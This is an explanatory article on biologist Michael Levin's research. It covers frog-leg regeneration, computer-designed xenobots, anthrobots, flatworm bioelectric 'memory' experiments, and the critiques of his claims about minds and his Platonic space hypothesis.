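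According to Tufts University's *Setting the Regenerative Process in Motion*, Levin and Kaplan founded the company Morphoceuticals to develop the treatment for patients, starting with tests in mammals. Russell and colleagues write that the BioDome can also redirect healing in mice, but they do not describe a regrown mouse leg. Treating people is a still more distant goal, and a human leg has far more tissue to replace.

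### Xenobots

Levin's best-known collaboration began with Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont who studies robots and artificial evolution. Sam Kriegman, then Bongard's doctoral student, developed the program that produced the designs, and Douglas Blackiston, a biologist in Levin's group, built them by hand from frog cells. The team called the results reconfigurable organisms. Its later paper *Biological Robots* explains that the term is an analogy with robots made of parts that engineers can rearrange. The popular name, xenobots, comes from *Xenopus*, the frogs' genus.

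The method is set out in Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*. It works as follows:

1. A program generates random bodies in a physics simulator, using passive blocks to represent skin and contracting blocks to represent heart muscle.
2. It scores each body on how far it travels in ten seconds. It deletes slow bodies and replaces them with randomly altered copies of faster ones, over and over. The team ran this search 100 times from different starting populations.
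3. The researchers keep designs that still move well when the timing of the muscle contractions varies at random, because they cannot control that timing in real tissue. They also discard shapes that living cells would not hold, since clumps of frog cells tend to close small gaps.
4. Blackiston takes stem cells from early frog embryos, lets them clump together, and carves the clump with fine forceps and a hot wire. He adds cells that will become heart muscle where the design calls for them.
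5. The team compares how the living version moves with the simulation, and uses any differences to constrain the next search.

The finished xenobots had no nervous system and lived for days or weeks without added food. They also closed cuts in their own bodies.

The researchers mainly tested whether a xenobot's design, and not just its muscle twitching, determined how it moved. Frog skin normally grows beating cilia, which could have pushed the body along, so the researchers suppressed them. They built six copies of one design and recorded 27 ten-minute trials. The copies moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. The researchers then turned the copies upside down for another 22 trials, and the copies covered much less distance, as the simulated version had when inverted.

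This is good evidence that a computer can design a living shape that moves as planned, at least for that one design. Simulated xenobots also evolved a pouch for carrying objects, but the team built only a body with a hole through it and no muscle. An early round of the search produced bounding gaits that were impossible for real xenobots, which always stayed in contact with the bottom of the dish. The researchers suggested that xenobots might someday deliver drugs, digest toxic waste or clear plaque from arteries, but they did not test any of these uses.

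In November 2021 the same four researchers reported that xenobots could make more xenobots. According to Brown (2021), in the University of Vermont news release *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, xenobots swim around a dish of loose frog stem cells and push hundreds of the cells into piles. Within a few days, the piles become new xenobots that can swim and gather cells themselves. Kriegman said that no known animal or plant replicates in this way.

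Xenobots of about 3,000 cells form spheres on their own, and these spheres normally produced only one generation of offspring. The researchers had a supercomputer search for a better parent shape. After testing billions of shapes over several months, it found a C, like Pac-Man, with a mouth that collects loose cells. C-shaped parents produced descendants down to great-great-grandchildren.

The phrase "self-replicating living robots" in the release makes xenobots sound more independent than they are. They do not divide or produce offspring from their own bodies, and they depend on researchers to supply a dish of loose stem cells. Levin attributed the behavior to the cells' "collective intelligence," but the gathering of loose cells may have a simpler explanation. In the 2020 study, moving xenobots had already swept debris into piles, and so had simulated versions made only of passive blocks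 and blocks that contracted at random times. It is more surprising that a pile of cells that would normally become tadpole skin then turns into something that swims.

Levin and Bongard later co-founded the Institute for Computationally Designed Organisms, a partnership between Tufts and the University of Vermont. As its name suggests, it studies living things whose form a computer has designed. They also co-founded a company, Fauna Systems. What appears to be the company's website lists the technology executive Naimish Patel as chief executive and two investors, Randy Castleman and Eugene Durenard, as the other founders. Castleman met Levin and Bongard while he was an entrepreneur in residence at the Wyss Institute. The site describes the careers of the people involved but not what the company makes.

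### Anthrobots, theory and former trainees

Gizem Gumuskaya, who earned her doctorate in Levin's laboratory, made a counterpart to the xenobot from human cells. In *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya and colleagues (2023) started with cells from the lining of adult human airways. These cells have cilia, which normally clear mucus. Under the right growing conditions, single cells multiplied into small swimming balls with cilia on the outside, which the researchers named anthrobots. They formed without being carved or having their shape designed by a computer. When the researchers placed clusters of anthrobots on a scratched sheet of human nerve cells in a dish, the nerve cells grew across the gap beneath them. The researchers did not know how the anthrobots caused this growth.

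Chris Fields, a biophysicist on the Allen center's staff, works with Levin on theory. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition in Diverse Embodiments* (2022), they proposed a way to compare problem-solving in very different systems. Just as an animal finds its way through physical space, a cell that changes which genes it uses, or a tissue that changes its shape, can be thought of as moving through a space of possible states. Researchers can then ask how well it reaches a particular state when something blocks its usual route. Levin also borrowed the line "The only thing that ever settles arguments is technology" from Fields, as quoted in Longreads' *What Is It Like to Be a Cucumber?* (2026).

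The Levin Lab lists 16 former doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, several of whom now run their own laboratories. Murugan is at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, where she still works with Levin and Kaplan on frog legs. Nestor Oviedo studies flatworm regeneration at the University of California, Merced. Daniel Lobo, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, builds computer models of how bodies take shape. He previously wrote a program with Levin that searched for a set of gene interactions to explain how a cut flatworm regrows the right parts. Kriegman completed his doctorate with Bongard, came to Tufts and the Wyss as a postdoctoral researcher, and now leads a robotics laboratory at Northwestern University.

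## How have honors, critics and his own public writing shaped his standing?

Levin has won most of his honors for laboratory work, but he owes much of his fame outside biology to his claims about minds.

Of Levin's honors, the Cozzarelli Prize is the one most clearly given for a specific result. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* awards it each year to a few of the papers it has published. Levin shared it with Kriegman, Blackiston and Bongard for their 2020 xenobot paper. Some sources date the prize to 2020, the year of the paper, while Levin's biosketch dates it to 2021, when the journal announced it.

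The Helen Hay Whitney Foundation, which supports young biomedical researchers, funded Levin's postdoctoral work from 1997 to 2000. In 2012 the International Functional Electrical Stimulation Society gave him its Scientist of Vision Award, and he delivered a keynote talk at its conference. The society's members use electric currents to restore movement in paralyzed people, so they were probably more willing than most biologists to take bioelectricity seriously.

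Tufts appointed Levin to the Vannevar Bush chair in 2011 and made him a Distinguished Professor in 2020. Both titles show how highly the university values him, though as his employer it is not an independent judge.

Two other honors are harder to assess. The biosketch lists a Kary Mullis prize for 2022, but not who gave it or why. Some biographies mention a Hebb Award, which the International Neural Network Society gives for work on biological learning, but it is not in the biosketch, whose entries end in 2022. The biosketch also counts keynote talks and a 2020 TED talk as honors, although those show that organizers expected him to interest an audience, not that they were rewarding a finding.

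Levin's earliest prize was the 1997 Alexander Imich Award, for a paper on cognitive science and consciousness. Imich was a chemist who also investigated psychic phenomena, so the award is little evidence of how mainstream scientists saw Levin, but it shows that he was already interested in the mind. In *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026), Levin writes that he has doubted physicalism, the view that everything is physical, for more than 40 years, but began to discuss this publicly only in 2025.

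### Writing about minds and AI

In 2018 Levin gave a talk called "What Bodies Think About" at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in Montreal. His subject was computation by cells outside the nervous system. Hutson (2021), in *Deer can regrow their antlers, and humans can replace their liver*, found it odd to see a developmental biologist at a meeting about translation software and self-driving cars.

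Two years later he and Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts, wrote the essay "Cognition All the Way Down" for the online magazine *Aeon*. They argued that biologists should treat cells and tissues as agents with goals, even if unthinking ones. Dennett had long defended the intentional stance, his term for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move by asking which move would help it win. Dennett was a firm materialist, and the stance requires nothing beyond physical parts, so a reader can accept the 2020 essay and still reject what Levin has proposed since.

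Levin wrote two essays for the magazine *Noema*, "Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI" (2024) and "Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)" (2025). The ACM Collective Intelligence conference recommended both on its 2025 speaker page for him.

In these essays and in interviews, Levin puts AI systems on one continuous scale with cells, animals and people, which he calls a "spectrum of persuadability" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*. A mechanical clock changes only if someone adjusts its parts, a thermostat needs a new setting, a dog learns from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. On this view, researchers can find out where an AI system belongs only by guessing which tools will work on it and then trying them. Levin also denies that a machine is fully described by its program, and he expects people to share the world with many new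 kinds of beings that matter morally, some of them part living and part machine. His position implies that every AI system has some degree of mind, but it doesn't settle how much a particular chatbot has.

Some journalists have been enthusiastic. New Atlas' *New intelligence model could upend biology, genetics, medicine and AI* called his ideas "absolutely wild" and assured readers that he was no crackpot, pointing to several hundred papers and nearly 30,000 citations. Those numbers are good evidence of his influence as a biologist but weaker evidence for his claims about minds, since other scientists may cite a paper for its methods or data without accepting his interpretation.

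### The two-headed flatworms

Levin's work on planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece, best shows how he gets from an experiment to a claim about minds. His group described the main experiment in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017).

The researchers cut the heads and tails off worms from a single cloned strain. They kept the trunks for three days in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions, and then moved them to spring water. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of nearly 600 trunks had grown a head at each end, and 72% looked normal. The rest had no eyes and an odd shape.

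When the researchers cut 100 of the two-headed worms again in plain water, all of them regrew two heads. Repeated cuts over several months gave the same result, although octanol washes out of a worm within a day and the treatment had not changed the worms' genes.

The normal-looking worms were more surprising. The researchers first assumed that the drug had failed to affect them, which happens in most experiments of this kind. But when they cut 155 of these worms in plain water, 23% grew two heads, almost the same proportion as after the original treatment. Before the cut, these worms had matched untreated ones in their tissues, stem cell distribution and the activity of important head and tail genes. A voltage-sensitive dye revealed a difference, though it could show only the outermost layers of cells.

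The researchers also gave two-headed worms a drug that alters their cells' voltage by blocking a proton pump. The drug could return the worms to growing a single head.

In *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017), Tufts University announced that the group had reset the worms' "bioelectric pattern memory." Levin explains this language in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, his 2022 account of how to study minds of all kinds. He treats the body's target shape as a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat. The cells build until the body matches it, and the drug changed the set point but not the machinery that builds toward it. He compares the worms to deer, in which a wound to an antler can cause an extra branch to grow at the same spot in later years, after the original antler has fallen off.

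### Memory or mechanism?

It is possible to explain much of this without mentioning memory or goals, and Levin's own laboratory has done so. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, built a computer model in which the direction of the worm's nerve fibers determines where heads and tails grow. It works as follows:

1. Motor proteins carry a signaling protein called Hedgehog along the nerves toward the tail. Other motors carry a second substance, which nobody has yet identified, toward the head.
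2. This transport keeps one protein, ERK, concentrated at the head end and another, β-catenin, concentrated at the tail end.
3. After a cut, the amounts of ERK and β-catenin at each wound set the odds that a head or a tail will grow there.

In a two-headed worm, the nerves run in two opposing directions, so a trunk cut from one already has the arrangement that produces two heads. The model correctly predicted the results of new kinds of cuts before the team made them. Its main weakness is that the direction of transport in planarian nerves is very hard to observe, so the researchers had to estimate it from images of stained worms.

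Sluys and Stocchino (2017), in *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, offered a simpler explanation for the repeated two heads. They found it unsurprising that a two-headed worm regrows two heads, because its trunk already contains two feeding tubes that face in opposite directions. They mainly disputed another claim from Levin's group, that a trip to the International Space Station had caused a worm to grow a second head. Only one of 15 trunks had done so. The trunks had been healing for about 78 hours before they reached the station, and two-headed worms sometimes appear on Earth without treatment. In 1963, a biologist reported four in a single culture.

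Their objection is very strong against the space claim. It also weakens the case for memory in the two-headed worms, since a body already organized around two opposite ends may need no separate record of its shape. But it does not explain the worms with one head and ordinary anatomy, in which something preserved an effect of the drug for weeks.

Whatever the worms preserved need not be a description of a body. They grew two heads about a quarter of the time, round after round, which looks more like a fixed probability than a stored body plan. Durant and colleagues themselves call the voltage pattern a switch. An earlier result is harder to explain with a two-way switch. Levin's group had altered electrical signals in flatworms and made them grow heads shaped like those of another species.

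Tracing the nerves in the normal-looking worms could help to separate these explanations. If the nerves run as they do in untreated worms, and a quarter of the animals still regrow two heads, the nerve model is incomplete. Researchers could also try to change the voltage pattern without disturbing the nerves, or the reverse, and see which one the new body's shape depends on. Octanol cannot settle this, because it blocks gap junctions, which let small molecules through as well as electrical signals.

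Neither experiment would show whether the cells have a goal, because a voltage pattern is just as mechanical as a nerve fiber. A thought experiment in *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (Durant, Lobo and colleagues, 2016) is more useful for that question. In it, researchers kill half the stem cells in a round-headed worm, replace them with stem cells from a pointed-headed species, and cut off the head. Durant, Lobo and colleagues argue that existing models, which mostly describe genes and signaling molecules, cannot predict whether the new head will be round, pointed or something in between, or whether it will ever stop growing. If researchers who treated the cells as working toward a stored shape could predict the outcome first, that would be a good reason to keep talking about goals.

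In a 2012 study, Levin and two collaborators disrupted electrical signals in frog embryos so that parts of the face formed in the wrong places. McCormick reports in *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* that they tracked 32 points on each face for several months as the animals grew. The misplaced parts moved unusual distances in unusual directions and ended up close to their normal positions. A fixed set of movements would have left the faces scrambled, so the tissue must have been correcting errors. This is only partial evidence of a mind, because a thermostat also corrects errors and few people would say it has one.

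Biologists have not settled what first determines whether a regenerating flatworm grows a head or a tail at a wound. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* names two possible starting events: a difference in voltage and the transport of signals to the wound. The more recent *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* implicates microtubules, the tracks inside cells on which motor proteins travel. This fits the transport model, but the researchers still describe the core mechanism as unresolved.

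### Stretched words

Critics accuse Levin of making claims that can't be disproved and of using words so loosely that they lose their meaning, according to Longreads' introduction to Elizabeth Weil's 2026 profile of him.

The flatworms show why the second charge is persuasive. If "memory" means any physical state that outlasts its cause, then both the worms and a dented car door have a memory. In ordinary use, the word implies that someone learned something. Levin told McCormick that even four chemicals can show Pavlovian learning if they interact in the right way, and that "there are no dumb machines." But if every system is intelligent to some degree, finding that a particular one is intelligent is not a discovery. The useful questions are how intelligent it is and what it can do that a simpler system cannot.

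Rorot (2026), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, raises a more technical worry in *Looking for keys in model organisms*. Rorot points out that researchers often interpret electrical activity in other cells as information processing because it resembles activity in neurons, so it would be circular to then treat those cells as independent evidence about how brains work. Researchers may also credit one structure with a function that depends on many others. However, Rorot is more favorable to the flatworm experiments than to similar claims about plants, because Levin's group intervened directly in the signals and observed what changed.

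Levin replies that new experiments and technology will settle the argument. "What I can contribute is ways to test some of those things," he told Weil. In IAI's *Memory and intelligence do not require a brain*, he says that treating cells as able to learn opens up ways to influence them without controlling every molecule.

This answers part of the criticism well. The claim that voltage stores a worm's body plan could turn out to be false, and so could a prediction that some tissue will learn from training. But a successful treatment would not show that "mind" is the right word for what the cells have. A biologist who thinks of cells as complicated machines could use the same treatment and expect the same result.

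### The Platonic space hypothesis

The charge that nobody could prove Levin wrong is most serious for his newest idea, that patterns of form and behavior come from a non-physical space of possibilities. He calls it Platonic space, after Plato. He described the idea at length in March 2025 in *Platonic space*, where he called his thoughts speculative and very much in flux. That fall he and Hananel Hazan, a colleague at the Allen center, began an online series of talks on it, which Levin announced in *Symposium on the Platonic Space* (2025). *Ingressing Minds*, a longer defense, appeared in the journal *Philosophies* in September 2026.

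One puzzle behind the hypothesis concerns xenobots and anthrobots. Evolution can explain why a frog's skin cells are good at being frog skin, because frogs with better skin left more offspring. But natural selection never favored any animal for being a good xenobot, so Levin asks where a xenobot's abilities come from. He says that critics are wrong to think this is his only reason, and he has broken his argument into steps so that they can say which one they reject. Together, the 2026 post and paper make these claims:

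1. Some facts are not physical. The pattern of prime numbers would be the same even if the constants of physics were different.
2. People discover such facts and do not invent them. Anyone who starts from a few basic assumptions about sets will eventually arrive at the same value for the number *e*.
3. These facts affect living things. Once evolution has produced an ion channel that responds to voltage, for example, it has something that works like a transistor, and it gets the useful properties of such a component for free.
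4. Mathematical truths are at one end of a spectrum of patterns, and some patterns further along it are kinds of minds.
5. A mind is related to its body in the same way that mathematical truths are related to physics.
6. Machines can receive these patterns too.

Many mathematicians would accept the first two claims, although philosophers have argued about them for centuries. The fourth is much harder to justify. Even if nobody chose the properties of prime numbers, that is no reason to think an abstract pattern can want or learn anything. Learning is a kind of change, and mathematical truths do not change.

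It is also hard to explain how such patterns could cause anything. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea that A causes B if changing A would have changed B. Researchers can apply this test to the voltage in a flatworm, but nobody can change the prime numbers to see what happens to an animal.

Sara Walker, a physicist and astrobiologist who has worked with Levin, prefers an evolutionary explanation. According to a Russian news report, *Разум существует за пределами материи* (Antipov, 2026), she suggests that unusual conditions may switch on genes that cells inherited from distant ancestors. New combinations of active genes could then give the cells abilities that nobody has seen before.

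Levin told IAI that xenobots turn on genes involved in responding to sound, and that they react to sound while normal frog embryos do not. If researchers disabled those genes and the reaction disappeared, Walker's explanation would look stronger. But Levin could reply that the genes are part of the physical interface through which a pattern enters the world. To support his hypothesis over hers, he would need a case where it predicts something that an explanation based on genes, physics and the environment does not.

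Levin and Walker also disagree about software. Levin and colleagues studied bubble sort, a simple procedure that orders a list by comparing neighboring numbers and swapping them. They prevented some of the items from moving. According to Antipov, the procedure sometimes made the list less orderly before it improved again, although nobody had programmed that strategy. Levin compares this to giving up an immediate reward for a larger one later. Walker answers that simple rules often have unexpected results when a program repeats them many times in changing conditions. Her explanation is simpler, since every step the program took followed from its rules.

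When Levin shared the *Philosophies* paper in September 2026, he wrote that of all the unpopular positions he had taken, this hypothesis had "by far generated the most pushback," according to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026). He apologized "for any shrapnel" to collaborators and colleagues, many of whom had worked with him on experiments that do not depend on the idea.

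Others are willing to explore it with him. In *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin and Resnik, a philosopher, discuss writing a paper on a different version of the model. *Corpus*, an online archive of Levin's work, lists a 2026 paper by the two in the journal *Biological Theory*.
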